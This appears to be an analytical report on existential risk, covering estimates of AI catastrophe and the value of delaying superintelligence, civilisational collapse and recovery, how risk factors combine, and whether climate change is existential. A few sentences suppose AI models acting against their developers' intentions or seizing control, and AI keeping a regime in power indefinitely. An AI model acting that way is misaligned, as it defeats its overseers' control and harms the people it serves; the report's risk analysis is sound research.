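McAleese applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This is between Ord's 10% for AI this century, which already accounts for serious safety efforts, and the 90% or more that McAleese thinks possible without any. He also guesses that each year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, so solving the problem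 would take about 50 years. On these assumptions, the risk would be 42% if superintelligence arrived in 2030 and 22% if it arrived in 2050, so the spread in forecasts of its arrival makes a large difference.

McAleese uses Ord's figures to compare that gain with the state risks people would face while they waited. Ord estimates that nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage each have about a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in a century, and natural risks add a little more. Together these risks come to about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the gain from a year of research. McAleese concludes that if there were no other dangers, people could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much state risk.

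But there are other dangers, mainly from other new technologies. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and for other risks that people create, including unforeseen ones, combine to about 8% this century. McAleese notes that this is close to Ord's 10% for AI, and says that speeding up AI might reduce the total risk if the 8% turned out to be larger. This seems to be the wrong comparison. His own earlier rule depends on how much risk one more year of delay adds, and a year's delay exposes people only to the technologies that arrive in that year. Spread evenly, 8% a century is less than 0.1% a year, which is under a tenth of the gain he expects from a year of research. On his numbers, the case for delay is therefore stronger than he suggests, unless the dangerous inventions come early.

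The figure of one percentage point a year is a guess, and it is the weak point of the argument. McAleese argues that an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough, because existential risks differ by several orders of magnitude. That is true for the comparison with state risks but not with other technologies, because at a tenth of his rate the harm and benefit of delay would be about equal. He also warns that delay could make computer hardware so cheap that many more groups could build a superintelligence, including some with no safety staff.

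Bostrom comes out much more in favour of haste because he counts different losses. He considers only people who are alive now, and he includes their ordinary deaths from age and illness. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching one immediately then raises life expectancy if

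*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

where *x* is the chance that it kills everybody. That holds for any *x* below about 97%. When he allows for safety improving over time, the best delay is usually still under ten years.

An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a death rate of roughly 2.5% a year, about 800 times McAleese's annual state risk, so it is not surprising that waiting looks harmful. The result also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised the average from 40 remaining years to only 60, the acceptable risk would drop to 33%. Bostrom also leaves future generations for later work, so he calculates how long existing people can expect to live, not how to minimise existential risk.

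### Why AI may be both kinds of risk

A transition can leave a state risk behind, as the invention of nuclear weapons did. Gan divides the danger from AI in the same way. Each month that a model of a given capability is in the world adds state hazard, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Each advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds step hazard. Slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged. A pause stops the step hazard, but the state hazard continues.

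*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same division, and starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe if developers go at full speed. This figure, which both papers take from the AI Futures Project, is a judgement rather than a measurement. If *H* is the sum of a hazard's monthly values, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*<sup>−*H*</sup>, so 75% corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. *Prizes, Shared Hazard* assigns half of *H* to each kind of hazard, and either half alone would give a 50% chance of catastrophe. If developers took twice as long over the same advances and learned nothing about safety in the extra time, the state hazard's half of *H* would double and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 87.5%.

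Extra time helps only if people use it well. *Prizes, Shared Hazard* assumes that a year of safety research would cut the hazard of every later model by nearly two thirds, which would more than make up for a long delay. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the hazard, and that a government would have to write its rules before finding out.

### Permanent damage and unrecoverable collapse

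Bostrom and Ord define existential risk in terms of humanity's potential, so damage to the planet counts as existential only if it permanently limits what people can do. Physical damage can therefore be permanent without being existential. Extinct species never return, for example, but civilisation has continued to develop after many extinctions. An existential catastrophe might also leave the planet physically much as before, if civilisation collapsed and never recovered.

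Evidence about recovery is hard to compare because writers mean different things by "collapse". Roman, in *Theories and Models*, quotes the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition, a rapid and significant loss of a society's political and social complexity. The fall of a single empire would qualify, and history has many examples of collapse in this sense. Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, defines it as the simultaneous failure of nearly all of the world's critical systems, such as industrial food, water, power and government, for more than six months, which has never happened.

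### What past disasters show about recovery

The Black Death is the most common example of recovery. The video channel A Happier World covers it in a summary of the philosopher William MacAskill's work on collapse. The plague killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and about a tenth of the people in the world. Europe's population took two centuries to recover, but the deaths did little to slow its technological or economic development. Some historians even think the plague helped, because survivors inherited more land and goods, and scarce labour raised wages and gave people a reason to invent machines.

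Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb. Rome's population did not surpass its ancient peak until the 1930s, about 1,400 years after the city's decline.

None of these cases is much like a worldwide collapse. The plague killed people but left their tools, fields and books intact. The survivors in Hiroshima had the rest of Japan around them, and when Rome fell other civilisations carried on. No collapse on record has killed more than 20% of the world's population, according to A Happier World, so we can only extrapolate to what would follow a loss of 90%.

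Rodriguez considers extinction within about a generation "exceedingly unlikely" if half of humanity dies and the infrastructure survives, and "very unlikely" if 90% die, leaving 800 million people with wrecked infrastructure and severe climate change. She thinks it is still "fairly unlikely" if 99.99% die, leaving 800,000. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

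Rodriguez expects leftover food and goods to keep some survivors alive for one to ten years while they learn to farm and fish. They might not learn in time. The Franklin expedition, more than a hundred explorers stranded in the Arctic, starved and sickened because they did not know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. But she estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, who already know how to feed themselves where they live.

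Her other argument is that survivors would live in scattered groups. Suppose 8 million people are left in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that they all die out is 0.99<sup>800</sup>, or about 1 in 3,000. This is the same arithmetic as for state risks, with groups in place of years. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 45%, though she does not believe that such large groups would be so likely to die out. The calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez acknowledges that it understates the risk if they are not. If there were even a 1% chance of an event that would kill every group, such as a lasting worldwide crop failure, the total risk could not be much below 1%, however many groups there were.

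### Would survivors rebuild?

Survivors would still have to rebuild, and in a draft published later Rodriguez puts the odds that humanity would regain technological civilisation at between 97% and 99.99%. She first estimates how long rebuilding would take, from about a century in the best case to 33,000 years in a pessimistic one. She then multiplies the years by the 1-in-870,000 yearly risk of natural extinction, which gives a risk of about 0.01% for a century and nearly 4% for 33,000 years.

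In this calculation, recovery fails only if a natural disaster wipes people out before they finish rebuilding. It assumes they would rebuild given enough time, which is much of what is in dispute. Farming began independently in several places, so it would probably begin again in a suitable climate, but the industrial revolution happened only once. In one of her more pessimistic scenarios, industry takes 90,000 years to follow farming. The same method would then give about a 90% chance of recovery, still assuming that industry eventually returns.

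Rodriguez warns that parts of the draft are probably substantially wrong. She wrote it in 2019 and 2020, and by the time she published it she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming might make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

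Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates that going from hunting and gathering to a modern economy would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He adds up three stages:

- about 2,000 years to establish farming villages, based on archaeological evidence from the Near East and on how long early populations took to recover from declines
- about 2,500 years to reach a complex pre-industrial state, the typical growth period in 23 historical series from different regions
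- about 500 years to industrialise, based on the falling share of workers in farming

These figures come from societies that completed each stage under favourable conditions, so they can't show how likely a society is to complete it. Jehn is fairly confident only about a return to pre-industrial levels, and only if the Earth is in reasonable condition. One of the studies he uses found that early populations recovered faster if they had been through more frequent declines, and modern civilisation has had few.

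The shortage of easily reached coal is another obstacle. *Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions charcoal as a possible substitute but leaves open whether it would work. Metals might be easier to get than they were the first time, since people could melt down what their ancestors had refined.

The population might not grow back either. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) examines standard population models. In a summary of the 2025 version, Alexandrie and Eden conclude that the usual long-run case for putting extinction prevention first depends on assuming a partial recovery after lesser catastrophes. Parfit's comparison of the two wars depends on the same assumption. *Irrecoverable collapse* adds that technological progress depends on population size, so a small population might also stay poor.

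Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on the subject for *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), summarised it in a comment on the A Happier World video. He considers both extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse unlikely, though neither can be ruled out. He thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's. *Odds of recovering values after collapse?* makes a similar distinction. It treats the recovery of technology as nearly certain and asks whether values such as democracy and equality would also return. Jehn's timetable does not make this distinction, so a rebuilt world of slave states would count as a success.

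### Hard cases

Four cases help clarify what "permanent" should mean, starting with the loss of the great ice sheets. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* lists the long-term collapse of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets among six climate tipping points that are highly likely at 1.5–2°C of warming. Nobody could undo the collapse on any timescale that governments plan for. But people could move their cities inland over the centuries and keep their science and institutions, so it would not in itself be an existential catastrophe.

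Suppose that nine people in ten die and the survivors' descendants rebuild. More than 7 billion people are dead, but if Jehn's figure of 5,000 years is about right, the interruption lasts only about 0.0005% of the billion years that the Earth should stay habitable. Bostrom and Ord would not call this existential. But as with Greaves's imagined regime, people at the time could not be sure whether it was permanent. A historian a thousand years later, in a world of villages and ox-carts, could not tell a slow recovery from one that had stopped for good.

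When an island state disappears under the sea, its people permanently lose their land, even if every one of them escapes. They may also lose their language and government within a few generations. On Bostrom's grid this loss is terminal but local, so the definition of existential risk excludes it, however completely the state is destroyed.

The hardest case is a regime that the people under it can never change. Ord counts such a regime as an existential catastrophe only if nobody can ever escape it, although it makes little difference to someone who lives and dies there whether it falls a century later or never. The formula for state risks suggests how demanding this condition is. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of surviving a century, but only about a 1-in-23,000 chance of surviving a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting ten thousand years, it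 would need an annual chance of falling of about 0.007%. No government has lasted nearly that long, so a claim that one could be permanent has to rest on something new, such as AI that could keep a regime in power after its founders had died.

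## Direct threats and factors that make other threats worse

Ord's 1-in-1,000 estimate for climate change measures direct risk, the chance that climate change will itself be the main cause of an existential catastrophe. But climate change could also contribute to catastrophes with other main causes. A drought could push two nuclear powers into a war from which nobody recovers, or years of disasters could leave governments too poor and distracted to contain an engineered virus. A ranking by direct risk would attribute the first catastrophe to nuclear weapons and the second to biotechnology, even if neither would have happened without climate change. A small direct risk therefore does not determine where a threat should rank, because the threat may also be a risk factor, a condition that raises the chance of existential catastrophe from other causes.

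### Ord's definition and the case of great-power war

Ord measures a risk factor by subtracting one probability from another. Let *X* be an existential catastrophe at some point this century, and let *f* be the level of the factor, such as the amount of warming. The factor's contribution to existential risk is:

*Pr(X | f = f<sub>sq</sub>) − Pr(X | f = f<sub>min</sub>)*

The vertical bar means "given that". The first term is the chance of catastrophe if the factor stays on its present course (the status quo), and the second is the chance if it were at its minimum. The difference is the risk that would disappear along with the factor. Ord also compares the status quo with the factor's highest possible level, because a factor that adds little risk today may be able to add much more. Both differences are in percentage points, so they can be compared with direct risks. Something that lowers the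 chance of catastrophe is usually called a "security factor", according to *Existential risk factor*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Ord's best-known example is a war between great powers. No past war has come close to ending humanity, and even the Second World War killed only about 3% of the world's population. But a new one might lead countries to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to rush worse ones into service, and the fear of war alone can make it harder for governments to cooperate on anything else. Ord asks readers to estimate the total existential risk over the next hundred years, and then how much of it would disappear if they knew that the great powers would not fight. He estimates that about a tenth would. Since his total is about one in six, great-power war contributes roughly 1.7 percentage points, more than most of the specific threats in his book.

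Ord's direct estimate for nuclear war is only 0.1%. Even if peace removed all of that risk, about 1.6 of the 1.7 percentage points would have to come through other threats, presumably mostly AI and engineered pathogens. His 1.7-point figure is therefore mainly a judgement about how badly hostile powers would handle new technology. It also implies that a war would raise the total risk substantially. If the chance of such a war were 20% (an invented number), the total risk would have to be 15% without a war and about 23% with one to average one in six.

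Ord says it is impossible to be precise about any of this. He has since written that nuclear war seemed "a forgotten menace" at the time, and that he had to argue that a great-power war could still happen.

### An illustration with climate stress

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that all threats other than climate change carry a combined 16% risk of existential catastrophe this century, which is close to Ord's total, and that climate stress raises this risk by a twentieth, to 16.8%. Climate change would then add 0.8 percentage points of risk indirectly, eight times as much as a direct risk of 0.1%.

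The result is proportional to the assumed twentieth:

| Assumed increase in the other risks | Indirect contribution, in percentage points | Multiple of a 0.1% direct risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| 1 in 160 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 1 in 5 | 3.2 | 32 |

Nobody has measured the right value, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Epidemiologists can compare smokers with non-smokers, but climate researchers have no unwarmed worlds to compare with ours. They can measure some intermediate steps, such as the effect of heat on harvests or violence, but they would still have to guess how much a given rise in violence adds to the risk of a permanent catastrophe.

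In the table, climate change's indirect contribution is larger than its direct one if climate stress raises the other risks by more than about 0.6%. This threshold is low only because the other risks are so high in this example. If they totalled 1% instead of 16%, raising them by a twentieth would add only 0.05 percentage points, half the direct risk.

More than half of Ord's total comes from AI, and it is not obvious that a hotter climate would make AI more dangerous. If it doesn't, the twentieth applies only to the remaining 6 percentage points or so, and the indirect contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.3 points. Someone who thinks AI poses no existential risk would also get 0.3. So people who agree about the climate can still disagree about how large a risk factor climate change is, because they disagree about AI.

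### Why the contributions don't add up

Suppose there is a 1% chance this century of a catastrophe that requires both a new pathogen and dense air travel, because without the flights health officials would contain the disease where it starts. Preventing the pathogen would remove the whole 1%, and so would grounding the planes. On Ord's measure, each therefore contributes one percentage point, so their contributions add up to 2 points even though the risk of the catastrophe is only 1 point.

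Epidemiologists have the same problem. Our World in Data's *Why isn’t it possible to sum up the death toll from different risk factors?* (2023) uses an invented example of five people who died after different amounts of exposure to hepatitis C, smoking and alcohol. Removing either hepatitis C or smoking alone would have prevented 60% of the deaths. Removing both would have prevented 80% rather than 120%, because at least two of the five people appear in both counts. For the same reason, if two factors account for 50% and 30% of deaths, it does not follow that something else explains the other 20%.

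The contributions can also add up to less than the whole. Suppose a heatwave and a cyberattack hit a power grid on the same day, and either alone would have made it fail. Preventing only one would not have saved the grid, so each one's contribution counts as zero, even though together they explain the entire failure.

In the climate illustration, the overlap is the 0.8 points. A table that gave climate change 0.9 points (0.1 direct and 0.8 indirect) and the other threats 16.8 would add up to 17.7, but the real total is about 16.9 because the table counts the indirect 0.8 twice.

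### Ways to share the credit

The simplest rule is to attribute each catastrophe to its last cause, which is roughly what people do when they estimate direct risks. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, another Effective Altruism Forum post ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), describes an awkward case for this rule, in which a pandemic kills much of humanity and then a war causes the permanent collapse of civilisation. People usually think of pandemics as risks and wars as risk factors, but here the war is the direct cause because it happened last. If the war had happened first, the pandemic would be the direct cause and the war would be the risk factor.

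Another approach is to remove the factors one at a time and credit each with the additional harm that its removal prevents. Epidemiologists do this when, for example, they estimate the share of deaths due to obesity after accounting for smoking. In the example of the five deaths, hepatitis C gets 60% if it is removed first, and smoking gets the remaining 20%. The shares now add up correctly, but they depend on the order of removal. Smoking would have received the 60% if it had been removed first, and in the example of the pathogen and the planes, whichever is removed first gets all the credit.

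Averaging over all possible orders avoids this. Game theorists call the result the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Hepatitis C and smoking then get 40% each, and the pathogen and air travel get half a point each. In the climate illustration, climate change gets its direct 0.1 points plus half of the overlap, for a total of 0.5, and the other threats get 16.4.

These shares depend on how finely an analyst divides the causes. If the analyst lists airlines and airports separately, the pathogen catastrophe has three necessary causes, and each gets a third of the credit. Air travel's share then rises from a half to two thirds, although the danger has not changed.

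Many decisions don't require dividing the overlap between threats. If a government could end climate stress, total risk in the illustration would fall by the full 0.9 points, whatever share of the overlap an analyst had given to climate change. The government needs to know how much each measure would reduce total risk and what it would cost. Catching new pathogens early and grounding every plane would prevent the same catastrophe, but the first is surely cheaper. The full differences are misleading only when someone adds them together, or compares one threat's direct and indirect contributions with another threat's direct risk alone.

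### Hazards and the system they strike

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual lists of threats encourage this kind of confusion. It argues that much research on catastrophic risk treats the hazard as if it were the whole risk, and so neglects what happens once a hazard strikes. It suggests that it may be more useful to think of one global catastrophic risk, to which many things contribute, than of a collection of separate risks. Liu and colleagues had already argued for more attention to vulnerability. Arnscheidt and colleagues add an account of where the vulnerability comes from, and the ideas of amplification and latent risk.

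Amplification is the process by which a hazard does far more damage than its direct impact. For example, when the container ship *Ever Given* got stuck in the Suez Canal in 2021, it cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Arnscheidt and colleagues compare the world to a ball sitting in a valley. If the valley is deep, the ball rolls back after a push, but if it is shallow, the same push may send the ball over the edge, and then it keeps rolling by itself. Vulnerability depends partly on how shallow the valley is, and amplification is the ball's continued rolling once it is over the edge.

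One argument is that three trends have made the world more vulnerable: closer connections, less diversity and greater dependence on technology. A thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall illustrates the first. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Trade works in much the same way. Diversity has declined in food production, with much of the world's food now coming from a few staple grains, companies and countries. Dependence on technology has grown so much that most people would not survive without industrial farming. Companies and governments gain from efficiency straight away, while the harm from lost resilience may fall on somebody else, years later.

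A latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. For example, warming might make it much harder to recover from a nuclear war, even if it did nothing to cause the war. Ord's subtraction would count this effect, which a table of direct risks would leave out.

Arnscheidt and colleagues make a good case that lists of hazards leave out a lot. It is harder to tell how much this matters for existential risk, because they do not estimate the size of any contribution and describe their framework as an incomplete model of causes. Examples like the *Ever Given* show that small shocks can spread, but that canal blockage fell far short of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 10% of humanity. They also accept that all three trends help people cope with smaller shocks.

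### Existing AI as a risk factor

Most discussion of AI as an existential risk concerns advanced AI. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that AI could add to existential risk even if advanced AI is never built. They use Ord's notion of a risk factor and consider only systems that already existed or that developers had a clear path to building.

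Much of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument is about power. Between countries, belief in an AI arms race may be harmful regardless of who is ahead. It can discourage cooperation, lead developers to skip safety precautions, increase investment in autonomous weapons and make war more likely. Between countries and companies, they worry that some technology firms have become hard to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country and Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site. The two sides later reached an agreement. Within countries, face recognition and predictive policing give governments more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also discuss how AI affects the quality and security of information.

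The arms-race pathway links two risk factors, since AI rivalry would raise the chance of a great-power war, which would raise other risks. If, for illustration, a tenth of the chance of such a war came from AI rivalry, AI would contribute about 0.17 percentage points through this route, based on Ord's figure of 1.7 points for great-power war. That is more than his direct estimate for climate change but far less than his 10% for AI itself. The 0.17 points are already part of the 1.7, so adding the two would count them twice.

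*Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* raises the question of whether Ord's 10% estimate for unaligned AI covers only systems that seize control, or also deliberate misuse and a slow handover of power to machines. If it covers all of these, the direct estimate already includes part of what looks like AI's indirect contribution to risk.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their pathways as a hypothesis and mostly set aside the benefits of AI, though they think it could do a lot to help people deal with existential risks. Their case that existing AI can raise some risks is plausible, but they do not claim to show that it raises the total risk. The Australian dispute is evidence that technology companies can put pressure on governments, though several more steps would have to follow before such pressure led to an existential catastrophe.

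### When almost anything is a risk factor

An obvious objection is that almost anything can be called a risk factor. Tired officials, bad schools and a shortage of microchips might each make some catastrophe slightly more likely. Most people's inattention to existential risk might contribute more than any single threat, but nobody could do much about it without returning to the particular threats that deserve attention.

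*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* goes further and doubts that the distinction between risks and risk factors means much. In probability theory, if a war makes a pandemic more likely, then learning of a pandemic also makes it more likely that there has been a war:

*Pr(X | Y) > Pr(X)* holds exactly when *Pr(Y | X) > Pr(Y)*

The mathematics is right, but it applies to correlation, and causes run in one direction. In an example from Our World in Data, heavy coffee drinkers get lung cancer more often, but only because more of them smoke, so giving up coffee would not lower their risk.

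Ord's question about great-power war has a similar weakness. Knowing that the great powers would not fight this century would also give readers reason to think that the world's leaders were fairly sensible, and sensible leaders would probably handle AI better too. Part of his estimate of a tenth may therefore reflect good leadership rather than the absence of war. In his later comments on climate change, Ord draws a related distinction between cutting emissions, which has lowered the risk, and evidence that the climate is less sensitive than people feared, which shows only that the risk was lower all along. To isolate the effect of war, readers would have to imagine that something prevented it and changed nothing else.

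Anyone who calls population growth, trade or anything else a risk factor should therefore explain how it causes harm. This also makes it easier to notice ways the same factor might reduce risk. For example, Ord lists global economic stagnation as a risk factor, but stagnation might also slow the development of dangerous technology. Tension between great powers makes cooperation harder, but it may also lead them to invest in better defences.

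They should also give a size, even a rough one. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in an exercise by the organisation Training for Good, approves of Ord's attention to risk factors but asks how anyone could use them to settle an argument. It imagines one person who ranks AI first because it has the highest probability, and another who ranks nuclear war first because it could happen sooner and would leave humanity weaker. Each can give more weight to the considerations that support the view they already held.

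Ord's subtraction shows how much the second person has to claim, though it does not settle that argument. On his figures, nuclear war would need to contribute at least 9.9 points indirectly, on top of its direct 0.1, to overtake AI. The threats other than AI and nuclear war total less than 7 points, so about a third of nuclear war's indirect contribution would have to come from making AI more dangerous.

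## Is climate change an existential risk?

Ord puts the direct risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000, while other writers describe warming as a threat to the survival of humanity. The two camps accept much the same climate science. Their disagreement is easier to locate if the case for calling climate change existential is split into four premises:

1. Warming could become extreme.
2. Extreme warming could cause a global catastrophe.
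3. That catastrophe could end civilisation or the human species.
4. The loss would be permanent.

To make the claims testable, this report defines extreme warming as 4°C or more above the pre-industrial average, and a global catastrophe as one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which is the Global Challenges Foundation's threshold.

### How much warming to expect

Future warming depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit and on how strongly the climate responds. Scientists summarise the response as climate sensitivity, which *The Sixth Assessment Report of the IPCC* (Somerville, 2025) defines as the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide (CO<sub>2</sub>) once the climate has settled. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* gives a best estimate of 3°C, with a likely range (at least two chances in three) of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range (at least nine in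 ten) of 2 to 5°C. Arrhenius's estimate of 4°C, made more than a century ago, is at the top of the likely range.

Each doubling adds roughly the same amount of warming. If *S* is the sensitivity and *C* the concentration of CO<sub>2</sub> in parts per million (ppm), the eventual warming over the pre-industrial level of 280 ppm is about:

*S × log<sub>2</sub>(C / 280)*

| Sensitivity | 560 ppm | 800 ppm | 1,300 ppm |
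|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 2.0°C | 3.0°C | 4.4°C |
| 3°C | 3.0°C | 4.5°C | 6.6°C |
| 4°C | 4.0°C | 6.1°C | 8.9°C |
| 5°C | 5.0°C | 7.6°C | 11.1°C |

The air now holds about 430 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide. If people kept emitting at today's rate, it would hold roughly 600 ppm in 2100. The full warming would take centuries to arrive because the oceans heat up slowly.

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) projects future warming in its yearly Emissions Gap Report. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), the newest edition projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, with further warming after that. The figure would be 2.6°C if countries carried out their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets. The world has already warmed by about 1.4°C, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns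 world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent analysis, projects nearly the same warming under current policies, 2.7°C, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C. The central forecasts and the top of that range are all well below 4°C.

### The chance of much more

Earlier forecasts of warming were higher. In *Climate Shock* (2015), the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman put the chance of eventual warming above 6°C at about one in ten. Many studies of climate damage also relied on RCP8.5, a scenario with very high emissions that people often described as business as usual. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* argues that this scenario was never a good guide to a world without climate policy. It instead uses the average of a range of no-policy scenarios, about 3.5°C of warming by 2100. From that baseline,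 it estimates that policy and technology have lowered expected warming by about 0.7°C, rather than the 1.7°C that a comparison with RCP8.5 would suggest.

The climate modellers who prepare scenarios for the next IPCC assessment have lowered the highest one. The World Climate Research Programme's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* says warming under the new highest scenario could still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate responds more strongly than expected.

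By a rough calculation, the chance of 4°C of warming by 2100 under current policies is probably a single-digit percentage, which is small but too high to ignore. If a climate sensitivity of 3°C gives 2.7°C of warming by 2100, a sensitivity of 5°C would give at most about 4.5°C (2.7 × 5/3). The actual figure would be lower because a more sensitive climate takes longer to reach its final temperature. The IPCC's range leaves perhaps a 5% chance that sensitivity is above 5°C.

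The calculation leaves out the possibility that governments could abandon their policies, or that thawing ground and burning forests could release more carbon than the models predict. It also leaves out any warming after 2100. UNEP calculates that every five years of emissions at today's level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. At that rate, going from 1.4°C to 6°C would take about 230 years. Warming of 6°C is therefore a serious possibility if people keep burning coal and oil on today's scale into the 2250s, but solar power has so far grown much faster than forecasters expected.

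### If the low clouds broke up

One proposed mechanism, the breakup of low clouds over the ocean, could cause far more warming than any of these projections include. These clouds, called stratocumulus, cover about a fifth of the tropical oceans and reflect 30 to 60% of the sunlight that hits them. In 2019 a team at the California Institute of Technology simulated them over a small patch of ocean and found that they broke up once CO<sub>2</sub> passed about 1,200 to 1,300 ppm. In the simulation, this let more sunlight reach the sea and warmed the world by a further 8°C.

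These clouds survive because their tops lose heat upwards. The cooled air sinks, and this churning draws up moisture from the sea to replenish the cloud. Extra greenhouse gas in the air above sends more heat back down, so the tops cool less and the churning weakens. As the cloud thins, the sea warms and gives off more water vapour, which traps more heat. Carbon Brief's *Extreme CO2 levels could trigger clouds tipping point* reports that the clouds in the simulation did not form again until CO<sub>2</sub> had dropped below 300 ppm, far below today's level.

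Losing the clouds lets the Earth absorb about 100 extra watts per square metre over 6.5% of its surface, or an average of 6.5 watts per square metre over the whole surface. The team multiplied this average by 1.2°C per watt, which gives a jump of about 8°C. But 1.2 is typical of the more sensitive climate models. With the IPCC's best estimate of sensitivity, the same calculation gives about 5°C.

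The threshold is even less certain. Air sinks over these regions and holds the clouds down, but that sinking should weaken as the world warms. When the team allowed for this, the clouds lasted until about 1,400 ppm with a slight weakening and about 2,200 ppm with a stronger one. Global climate models do not show the break-up at all, but this is poor evidence against it because their grids are far too coarse to represent such clouds. Different regions might also lose their clouds at different times, which would make the jump more gradual.

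At today's rate of emissions, CO<sub>2</sub> alone would take about three centuries to reach 1,200 ppm, although other greenhouse gases would bring the date forward. At that concentration, the world would eventually be more than 6°C hotter even without the loss of clouds. The cloud result is therefore a good reason never to burn all the fossil fuel in the ground, but it adds very little to the risk this century.

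### Heat and harvests

The second premise is that such warming could kill at least 800 million people. Heat can kill directly. People cool themselves by sweating, but sweat evaporates poorly in humid air, so researchers use the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (2010) that a few hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C would kill even a healthy person resting in the shade. They estimated that about 7°C of warming would make some regions uninhabitable by this measure, and that 11 or 12°C would make the places where most people now live uninhabitable too.

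In later laboratory tests, young, healthy volunteers began to overheat at wet-bulb temperatures nearer 31°C, so Sherwood and Huber's thresholds are probably too high. Older people die at much lower temperatures. Climate Action Tracker counts more than 50,000 heat deaths in the summer of 2026 in Europe, where wet-bulb temperatures seldom get near either limit.

Food shortages are the more likely cause of mass death. Andrew Hultgren and colleagues, in *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (2025), estimate that each degree of warming reduces the world's crop production by about 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of what people need. At that rate, warming from 1.4 to 2.8°C would reduce production by about 170 calories. Warming to 6°C would reduce it by about 550 calories, or a fifth of what people need, if the trend held that far outside the data.

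Even that would not by itself starve a tenth of humanity, because about a third of the calories in crops now go to feed animals, and people could eat some of those crops instead. But poor countries that import grain would suffer first, and a sudden decline would be harder to cope with than a steady one. Michelle Tigchelaar and colleagues (2018) calculated the chance that the four largest maize exporters would all lose more than a tenth of their crop in a given year. It is close to zero today, but in their model it rises to 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. The model assumes that farmers would keep planting today's varieties in the same places, though they would surely change what they plant or where.

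### Tipping points

Some parts of the climate system have a tipping point, a threshold past which their own feedbacks keep them changing. As an ice sheet melts, for instance, its surface sinks into warmer air, which makes it melt faster. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by about 160 scientists led from the University of Exeter, concludes that warm-water coral reefs have already passed their tipping point of about 1.2°C of warming. Some coral scientists disagree. Peter Mumby, for example, accepts that reefs are declining but thinks that some could adapt and survive even 2°C.

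The report also warns that the Amazon rainforest could start to die back at about 1.5°C of warming if deforestation continues, and that the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries heat to northern Europe, could collapse below 2°C. On current policies, the world will pass both levels this century. Moderate warming could therefore set off very large changes, so the second premise doesn't depend entirely on the first.

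Most of these changes would do regional damage and add only a few tenths of a degree to the global average, so they would not start a runaway process like the one on Venus. The Greenland ice sheet would take many centuries to melt, but the Atlantic currents might collapse in only decades, which would harm farming directly by cooling Europe and shifting the tropical rains. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated in 2022 that such a collapse, combined with 2.5°C of warming, could remove about half the land suitable for growing wheat and maize. Of all the tipping points, this one seems the most credible way for moderate warming to cause a famine on the scale of the second premise.

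### The actuaries' estimate

The most dramatic published death tolls come from *Planetary Solvency* (2025), a report by the University of Exeter and the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the British professional body for people who calculate insurance risks. The report sorts possible outcomes into classes of severity. The "catastrophic" class pairs 2°C of warming by 2050 with more than 2 billion deaths and the loss of a quarter of the world's economic output. The "extreme" class pairs 3°C by 2050 with more than 4 billion deaths and the loss of half of output.

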